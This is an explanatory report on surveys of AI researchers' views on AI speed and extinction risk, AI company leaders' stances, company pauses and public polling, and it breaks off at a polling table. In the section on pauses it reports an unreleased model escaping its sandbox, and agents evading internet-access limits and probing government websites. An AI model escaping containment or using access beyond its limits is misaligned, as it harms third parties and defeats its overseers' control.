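Andreessen, Soares and Buterin are prominent partly because they hold unusually firm views, but AI researchers as a group are split almost evenly over speed. The best recent evidence on their views of both speed and danger is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, and the mean estimate was 18%.

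AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The results probably underrepresent researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems but now publish less of their work.

### What the speed question measures

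Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so the race argument doesn't apply. A researcher who wants American companies to hurry only because Chinese companies won't wait has no reason to choose "faster", since the Chinese companies would speed up too. Someone can also choose "slower" and still oppose a pause by one country alone. The question is therefore close to the choice Ana and Ben faced.

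It is less clear what respondents took "progress" to mean. The most natural reading is more capable systems, but the question doesn't separate frontier development from wider adoption, so someone who shares Buterin's view has no obvious answer. The question is also about what would make people optimistic, and a researcher might feel most optimistic about slower progress but think that any law to slow it would do more harm than good.

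"Current pace" meant the pace of late 2024. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and if other companies have sped up too, some of the 29% who were content with the 2024 pace would now have to answer "slower" to get it back.

### More worry, but no more support for slowing down

AI Impacts asked the same questions in October 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. The 2023 mean for existential risk comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which reanalyzed 1,321 of the answers on that topic.

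| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the results | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Most optimistic with faster progress | 38.4% | 34% |
| Most optimistic with the current pace | 27% | 29% |
| Most optimistic with slower progress | 34.7% | 34% |
| Of these, "much slower" | 5% | 9% |
| Median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean risk | 16.2% | 18.3% |
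| Even chance of machines that beat humans at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

The median risk estimate doubled, but researchers' worry probably grew by much less. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean, which reflects every answer, rose by only two percentage points.

Meanwhile, the total share who preferred slower progress didn't rise. In 2023, three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower", according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*. By 2024, more of those who wanted slower progress wanted it much slower. So researchers became somewhat more worried and their worst-case estimates rose, but few seem to have changed sides on speed. This is only weak evidence that views on risk and speed change independently, since different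 people answered each time.

Neither average describes a typical researcher. Kauk found that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. He then put the same question to 241 large language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Someone who asks a chatbot about the danger will probably get the impression that researchers agree more than they do. The models' answers can't confirm the surveys either. The models have probably learned from the surveys, since 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters.

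### How many researchers are both worried and in favor of speed?

Many researchers are both hopeful and seriously worried about AI. In the 2023 survey, 68.3% thought that machines able to outperform humans at every task would be more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

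This splits people's fears by their hopes, but not by the speed they prefer. A table that split p(doom) answers by preferred speed (a cross-tabulation) would show how many researchers think like Ana.

The 2024 totals suggest that at least roughly one researcher in seven saw a 10% or greater risk of extinction but wanted AI progress to continue at its current pace or faster. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of its question about extinction, 51% of researchers gave a risk of at least 10%. Only 34% preferred slower progress. Even if all of them were among the 51%, that leaves 17% who gave a risk of at least 10% and didn't choose slower progress. About 3% of researchers aren't counted under slower, current or faster progress, so at least 14% were worried and chose the current pace or a faster one. These figures are approximate because the totals are rounded and not everyone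 answered every question.

The totals don't show how many worried researchers wanted AI to go faster. The next table gives two possible breakdowns per 100 researchers, both of which fit the published results.

| Number who gave a risk of at least 10% | Of the 34 who chose "faster" | Of the 29 who chose "current" | Of the 34 who chose "slower" | Of the other 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If worried people avoid speed | 0 | 14 | 34 | 3 | 51 |
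| If worried people favor speed | 34 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 51 |

In the top row, researchers who want faster progress resemble LeCun and see little danger. In the bottom row, they all resemble Ana. The top row is very likely closer to the truth, because Field found that experts who took catastrophic risk more seriously also tended to want artificial general intelligence later. But his sample was small, and even a strong correlation allows many exceptions.

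Anyone could make the missing 2023 table comparing researchers' preferred speed with the probability they gave for extinction, because the answers and AI Impacts' code for analyzing them are public. AI Impacts put most questions to a random part of the sample but asked nearly everyone about extinction, so most people who gave a preferred speed should also have given a probability. The table wouldn't include how much each researcher thinks a delay would reduce the danger, so it couldn't show whether those who are worried but support speed have a consistent reason.

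Researchers agree more about safety research. In 2024, 72% wanted more or much more of it. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 35% both wanted more safety research and chose the current pace or a faster one. Many supporters of speed evidently think the right response to the danger is to do more safety research without slowing AI development.

### Inequality, misuse and loss of control

AI Impacts also listed harms that AI might cause in the next thirty years and asked researchers how much concern each deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 83% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 77%. Between 69% and 72% said the same about worsening inequality, authoritarian rulers who use AI to control people, and dangerous groups that use AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses. Fewer, 43% to 46%, said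 so about powerful AI with badly set goals or AI that causes a catastrophe.

Researchers worry more about harms that people cause with AI than about harms that AI causes on its own. A virus engineered with AI could be as catastrophic as an AI outside human control, yet it concerned about as many researchers as inequality did.

Researchers' level of concern probably also reflects how likely they think a harm is. A researcher who is sure that AI will worsen inequality, and sees a 5% chance of losing control of AI within thirty years, could reasonably be more concerned about inequality without thinking it the worse outcome. The main version of the extinction question had no time limit, so some of the danger researchers had in mind may lie more than thirty years away.

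Their forecasts about automation are much harder to interpret. The median forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would choose. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. A researcher thinking about tasks seems to expect mass automation within a working lifetime, but the same researcher may expect it to take most of a century when thinking about occupations.

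In nearer-term forecasts, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, reports that the panel's median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity, but it doesn't show what the panel's members think about extinction.

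Some experts count economic harm as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts from several countries rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical safeguards, five remained above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment.

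The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. That sum is about a third of 1% of annual US output. If AI eliminated a fifth of office jobs and 7 million people each lost $50,000 a year in pay, they would lose $350 billion in the first year. This is more than three times the study's financial threshold, so the layoffs would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died and the government replaced every lost wage. A 10% chance of such an outcome is very different from a 10% p(doom), but both could be reported as a 10% risk of catastrophe.

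### Why 3% and 10% don't contradict each other

In another large survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked in an open question what worried them most. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

The team read and sorted thousands of these answers by hand. In the team's own account, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder calls researchers' concerns "plural, immediate, and socially-grounded". The article says that what worries researchers is "not human extinction".

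That answer goes beyond what the survey found. A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as her main worry, because misinformation is already here and she is sure it does harm. If every researcher thought like her, AI Impacts would find a median of 10%, and O'Donovan and colleagues would find nobody who named extinction.

People also answer an open question with what comes to mind first, whereas a question about the probability of extinction makes them consider it even if they never have. The 3% is therefore a better guide to what researchers would raise if a minister asked for their advice, and the 10% to what they would say if asked about extinction.

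The surveys found similar priorities among researchers. AI Impacts also found that researchers were more concerned about deepfakes and inequality than about AI with the wrong goals. Katja Grace, who leads its surveys, accepts that AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues than about extinction.

### Tools, agents and inevitability

Field's survey of 111 experts may explain why researchers disagree about danger. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. People in the first cluster tend to think that humans will be able to limit an AI system or switch it off, as LeCun and Andreessen do. People in the second think it may develop aims of its own, which is Soares's concern.

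Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

Field's result might mean that understanding the arguments makes people worried, or that people who are already worried read more about them. AI Impacts' much larger survey suggests that familiarity makes little difference. In 2023, researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else, and those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

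The two clusters may partly reflect what Field asked. If his statements had also covered wages, he might have found experts who thought AI was fully controllable and feared that employers would use that control to replace workers.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to support developing AI fast. One possible reason is that delay seems pointless to someone who thinks the outcome is fixed, although people can believe something is inevitable and still want it to happen later. Support for speed could also lead to the belief in inevitability, since people who enjoy building something may find it comforting to think that somebody would have built it anyway.

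Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at frontier companies were more inclined to expect explosive progress, and academics were more skeptical. Almost all the interviewees supported measures to make AI development more transparent, but they were split over "red lines", meaning limits that developers may not cross. The interviews are useful mainly as evidence that people who understand the technology well can agree about a danger and still disagree about limits.

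### How far to trust the surveys

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace defends the 2023 survey against the complaint that nonresponse makes the results worthless. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. She also points to O'Donovan and colleagues, who got a 4% response rate and appear to have excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace is comparing her own work with a rival's, but the difference in response rates is real.

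A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply have different opinions from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering payment and by describing the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress". Few respondents seem to have quit in protest at questions about extinction, since 95% of those who answered any questions in 2023 reached the end of the survey.

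Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, who are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared AI. Only about 10% of respondents had thought about the subject a great deal, so committed safety researchers can't have determined the median by themselves.

That still leaves skeptics who refuse to take part, as Dietterich did. Grace estimated from a very small informal poll that perhaps 10% of those who don't respond stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks that is probably too high. Suppose the estimate is right for 2024, all of these people would have given a risk below 10%, and everyone else who didn't reply resembles those who did. The share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would then fall from 51% to about 46%, and the median would be a little below 10%. The general picture wouldn't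 change.

The last of these assumptions is the one nobody can fully check. If most of the 90% who didn't reply were uninterested because they think the danger is negligible, the true median could be far lower. AI Impacts compared some groups and found only modest differences. For example, women replied about two thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but they gave higher risk estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

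Dietterich's objection to assuming that superhuman machines will exist is a fair criticism of the finding about worried optimists, who had to make that assumption, but it doesn't apply to the 5% and 10% medians. The extinction questions are only about "future AI advances" or people's inability to control future AI, so a respondent who doubts that superhuman machines will ever exist can answer with a low number.

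His doubt that most respondents analyze the risk carefully is harder to answer. Grace herself writes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, as the 56-year gap between their predictions for tasks and for occupations illustrates. She also describes a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which some people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before estimating the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

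Grace replies that someone who means a tiny fraction of 1% would probably enter 0% or 1%, and that many researchers gave far more than 5%. This convincingly answers the idea that 5% is just a clumsy way to write "almost never". It doesn't show that the usual format produces the better estimate, and she doesn't claim it does. Grace also thinks literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind, so the headlines Scientific American described, about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, overstated the survey's findings.

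### Polls since the summer of 2026

All these answers date from before the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for slower frontier development. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of them wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll, with the answers for slowing and stopping added together.

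This result does not show a rise from the 34% in 2024. Cybernews asked specifically about frontier development, and the 103 people who chose to answer a news site's questions may not resemble the authors AI Impacts contacted.

The poll shows the same mixture of hope and fear. About 30% of the researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good. Those who found the risk plausible and those who expected a good effect add up to more than 100%, so at least 12% of the researchers must have both considered a major risk by 2031 plausible and expected AI to turn out well.

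## What have AI company leaders and staff said and done about speed?

AI company leaders are both hopeful and afraid, much like the surveyed researchers, but they also decide how fast their companies build. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written at length about AI's benefits and dangers, so his essays since 2024 show what he feared at each point and what pace he asked for.

### Amodei's changing advice

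In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Amodei described what AI could do if people managed its risks. He thought it might bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He wanted a coalition of democracies to scale AI up quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries, and he didn't ask the industry to slow down.

In May 2025, along with his warning about entry-level office work, he told Axios that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. Again he didn't ask for a slowdown, and he compared AI to a train that people couldn't stop but could still steer. He wanted companies to be honest about what was coming and suggested a tax on AI revenue to share the gains.

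Amodei wrote about catastrophic risk again in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei saw a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and well, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. But he wanted to start with a mild law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, according to SiliconANGLE. He wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable.

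By June, Amodei wanted more than disclosure, and he wanted some things to move faster and others slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that the government should be able to block the release of frontier models that pose unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also proposed wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, partly to slow job losses and give people time to adjust. He wanted drug regulators to move faster because he was more worried about them delaying new medicines than about them missing important risks. This is close to Buterin's position, except that Amodei would also slow down layoffs.

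That same month, two of his colleagues, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together, as Quartz (2026) reports. They weren't yet asking anyone to use it.

Amodei asked for a delay in September, partly because he thought it could achieve much more than it would have in 2023. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk", because researchers now have models worth studying. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment, learn to see what happens inside models, and test them better.

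A year before he changed his advice, he had already put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, so he didn't have to become a pessimist to change it. Like the hypothetical Ben, he wants to wait because he thinks waiting would make AI much safer.

In his November essay, Amodei still opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that last belief. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out if it were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states and leave only the other two reasons.

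### Altman, Zuckerberg and Huang

In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He is more optimistic about AI's economic effects. In June 2025 he predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but that the world would get rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they never could before.

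Altman backed Amodei's call for slower frontier development on the day it appeared. Two days later, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, he warned that people could lose control of the future to AI and that a single person or company could gain too much power. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and raising the limits as safety techniques improved. They wrote that OpenAI would abandon superintelligence rather than let people lose control of their future, but in the same essay they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

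The proposal relies on agreement among the developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei wants the limits set by law. He and Altman now describe the danger in similar terms, so they differ mainly over who should be able to stop them.

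Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has long been less worried. In 2017 he called warnings of an AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible". In July 2025 he promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help individuals pursue their own goals. He said rivals instead wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts. He accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. But in September 2026 he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

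Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. He expects AI to change every job and eliminate some, but he thinks people will mostly lose work to other people who use AI. In January 2026 he complained that talk about the end of the world discourages the investment that would make AI safer. He also disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI developers trained fewer models.

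| Leader | Jobs | Catastrophe | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Large losses, possibly lasting | Serious, but good choices can make the risk very small | Slow the frontier by law, without a pause |
| Altman | Whole classes of jobs will go, but new wealth will help | Loss of control, or too much power for one person or company | Keep building within limits that developers agree on |
| Zuckerberg | AI should help individuals, not replace all work | New safety concerns that need care | No industry-wide slowdown |
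| Huang | Every job changes, and people who use AI do best | Doomsday talk does harm | No slowdown |

Zuckerberg and Huang fit the usual assumption that people who worry less about AI risk want faster development. Amodei and Altman did not, at least until September 2026. They spent years building frontier models as fast as almost anyone while warning that such models might lead to disaster.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Amodei's essay pointed towards "the right path forward", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Someone can consistently want every company to slow down while refusing to slow down alone, but Google's support for pacing had not visibly slowed its releases.

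### Staff who left and staff who stayed

In July 2026, employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used the same phrase as a slogan in his September essay and linked to the letter.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September because he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, puts the audience for his posts at more than 170 million within days, though such figures usually count total views rather than separate viewers. Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks it is irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill us, but he notes that some of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic backed the warning.

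Coxon's estimate and Anthropic's could both be right. In August the company rated the risk of its current models going out of control as "low", up from "very low", while Coxon was talking about everything the whole industry might build in ten years.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon, then published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania, a Czech technology site, summarizes them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. A researcher at Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high.

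He stays because he believes his work directly reduces the danger, and says he would leave otherwise. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic, left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. They disagree about how much one employee can do from inside. A safety researcher who thinks her work lowers the risk of extinction by even a tiny amount has a strong reason to stay, however high that risk is. But she also has to consider whether she helps the company recruit, reassure regulators and build faster. She can't easily measure either effect, and her salary gives her a reason to believe she does more good than harm. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

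Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop unilaterally. The coming months will test that a little, since at least two of them have now slowed down for a while without waiting for the others.

These interviews show that some people at the leading companies have high estimates of extinction risk, but not how many. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It found interviewees through its own contacts, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Members of safety teams are overrepresented, and Palisade had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. AI Impacts' survey had a far better sample, but it covered researchers in general rather than staff at these companies.

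Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said in November that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He was speaking for himself, and Mother Jones calls his view an outlier even among people who fear AI.

### Pauses and delays

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The pause lasted a little over two weeks for GPT-6 Astra, its newest model at the time, and OpenAI afterwards released Astra to a limited set of users, The Indian Express reports.

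In September OpenAI stopped again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after its agents got around limits on their internet access and probed American government websites. It also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits its operators set. Anthropic had also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer and admitted to similar but less severe incidents.

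OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real disadvantage to its competitors. That is probably true, but a company whose agents have attacked another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop them, even if nobody there worries about extinction. So these pauses are fairly weak evidence of what executives believe about catastrophe.

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI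 and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had been making models more capable moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Amodei admitted they would make up some of the lost time. He called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

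Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successor. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since it would keep the cycle of self-improvement from speeding up out of control. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to become dangerously capable after it starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's own reasoning, then, the law he proposes might be enough, but Anthropic's voluntary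 wait is far too short. Even these totals overstate the delay, since researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

Eli Lifland and his *AI 2027* colleagues think even the longer wait is too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China isn't nearly that long, so they want an early pause followed by negotiations for an international agreement.

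Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes this but reports that both companies have given evaluators less than full access because they want to protect their trade secrets.

### How fast was Anthropic working?

METR assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a period that included the weeks before and after Amodei's call to slow down. It mainly concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. On Anthropic's own index of test results, scores had risen 1.9 times as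 fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and individual productivity isn't the same as company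 progress. The index covers only tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the evidence was commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead. Without the evidence, outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. METR takes no money from AI companies, though one author of the report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

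The finding mostly supports what Amodei said, since his first reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Some headlines presented it as proof that he says one thing and does another, but most of the measured year had passed before he published his essay. The finding also shows how little a six-week delay changes. If Anthropic made progress at twice its old rate but stopped completely for six weeks of the year, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast that year as it used to.

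### Belief, money or marketing?

Amodei and Altman might sincerely believe the race argument, that dangerous AI is coming anyway, so careful companies should be among those that build it. They might be serving their companies' commercial interests, or they might talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful. A person can have all three motives and may not know which matters most.

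Altman wrote about extinction before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so their fears did not begin as advertising. This does little to explain why they repeat the warnings now, when investors are listening. Amodei published his September essay about two months before Anthropic sold its shares to the public, and his November essay 11 days after. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the writer Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of the September essay, though he himself takes Amodei at his word.

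Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down and believed Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". He had a good case in June, when Anthropic hadn't delayed anything, but the delay in November weakens it somewhat.

The commercial explanation doesn't require anyone to lie. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) points out that a pause by competitors is convenient for a company that would keep bringing in billions of dollars of revenue. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly thinks that regulations written for companies with many lawyers would let the leading companies keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei presents coordination as a way for developers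 to do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. But someone who sincerely believed the race argument would want the same thing, so his support for coordination doesn't show which motive is stronger.

It is more useful to compare what a company says in public with what it writes in private, because a company that uses danger as marketing should exaggerate it in public. Anthropic seems to have done the opposite in August. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the company publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models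 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning.

This is one comparison on one question, and Anthropic had reasons for caution, since it thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that the company emphasizes every alarming fact. It fits better with commercial interest, because a company that admits to crossing its own warning threshold invites pressure to slow down.

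Amodei's position on liability is also hard to explain as marketing. He wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every AI law. That could cost Anthropic a lot of money if its products are as dangerous as he says. But Congress may never pass such a law, so he risks little by supporting it.

Several kinds of evidence would separate the explanations better:

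- Internal messages from before a public warning would show whether executives discussed the danger among themselves in the same terms.
- A company that is behind its rivals gains little from a general freeze. If it slowed down anyway, commercial interest would be a poor explanation.
- Support for a rule that would hurt the company more than its competitors would be hard to explain as self-interest.
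- Warnings that faded after a company had raised its money would point to marketing.

Anthropic's own decisions will provide some evidence of whether Amodei means what he writes. If its safety work isn't ready in January and rivals have gained ground, he will have to choose between a longer delay and his company's lead, this time with public shareholders. He also says the 14-day wait may get longer. Waiting 60 days when no law requires rivals to do the same would be a far larger sacrifice than any Anthropic has made so far, and much stronger evidence that he means it.

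## What does the public fear, and which fears go with wanting AI slowed?

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before Amodei asked for frontier AI development to slow down. In February 2026, 63% of adults held that view and only 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AI researchers were split almost evenly about its speed.

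Large majorities of Americans also expect AI to eliminate jobs and want it to stay under human control. Pollsters have published very little that connects a person's fears to the pace that person wants, and some of it doesn't fit well with the idea that fear of job losses, or of losing control of AI, explains why people want it slowed.

### How many people think AI is moving too fast?

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's essay. In this survey, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

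YouGov (2026) found a higher figure, 71%, in a poll for The Economist in early May, partly because people couldn't answer that they were unsure. The published questionnaire let them say only that AI was moving too fast, at the right pace or too slowly (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). When YouGov (2026) asked about pace again three weeks later, 65% said "too quickly" and 12% gave none of the three answers. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who didn't choose one of the three.

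| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, as a share of these three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
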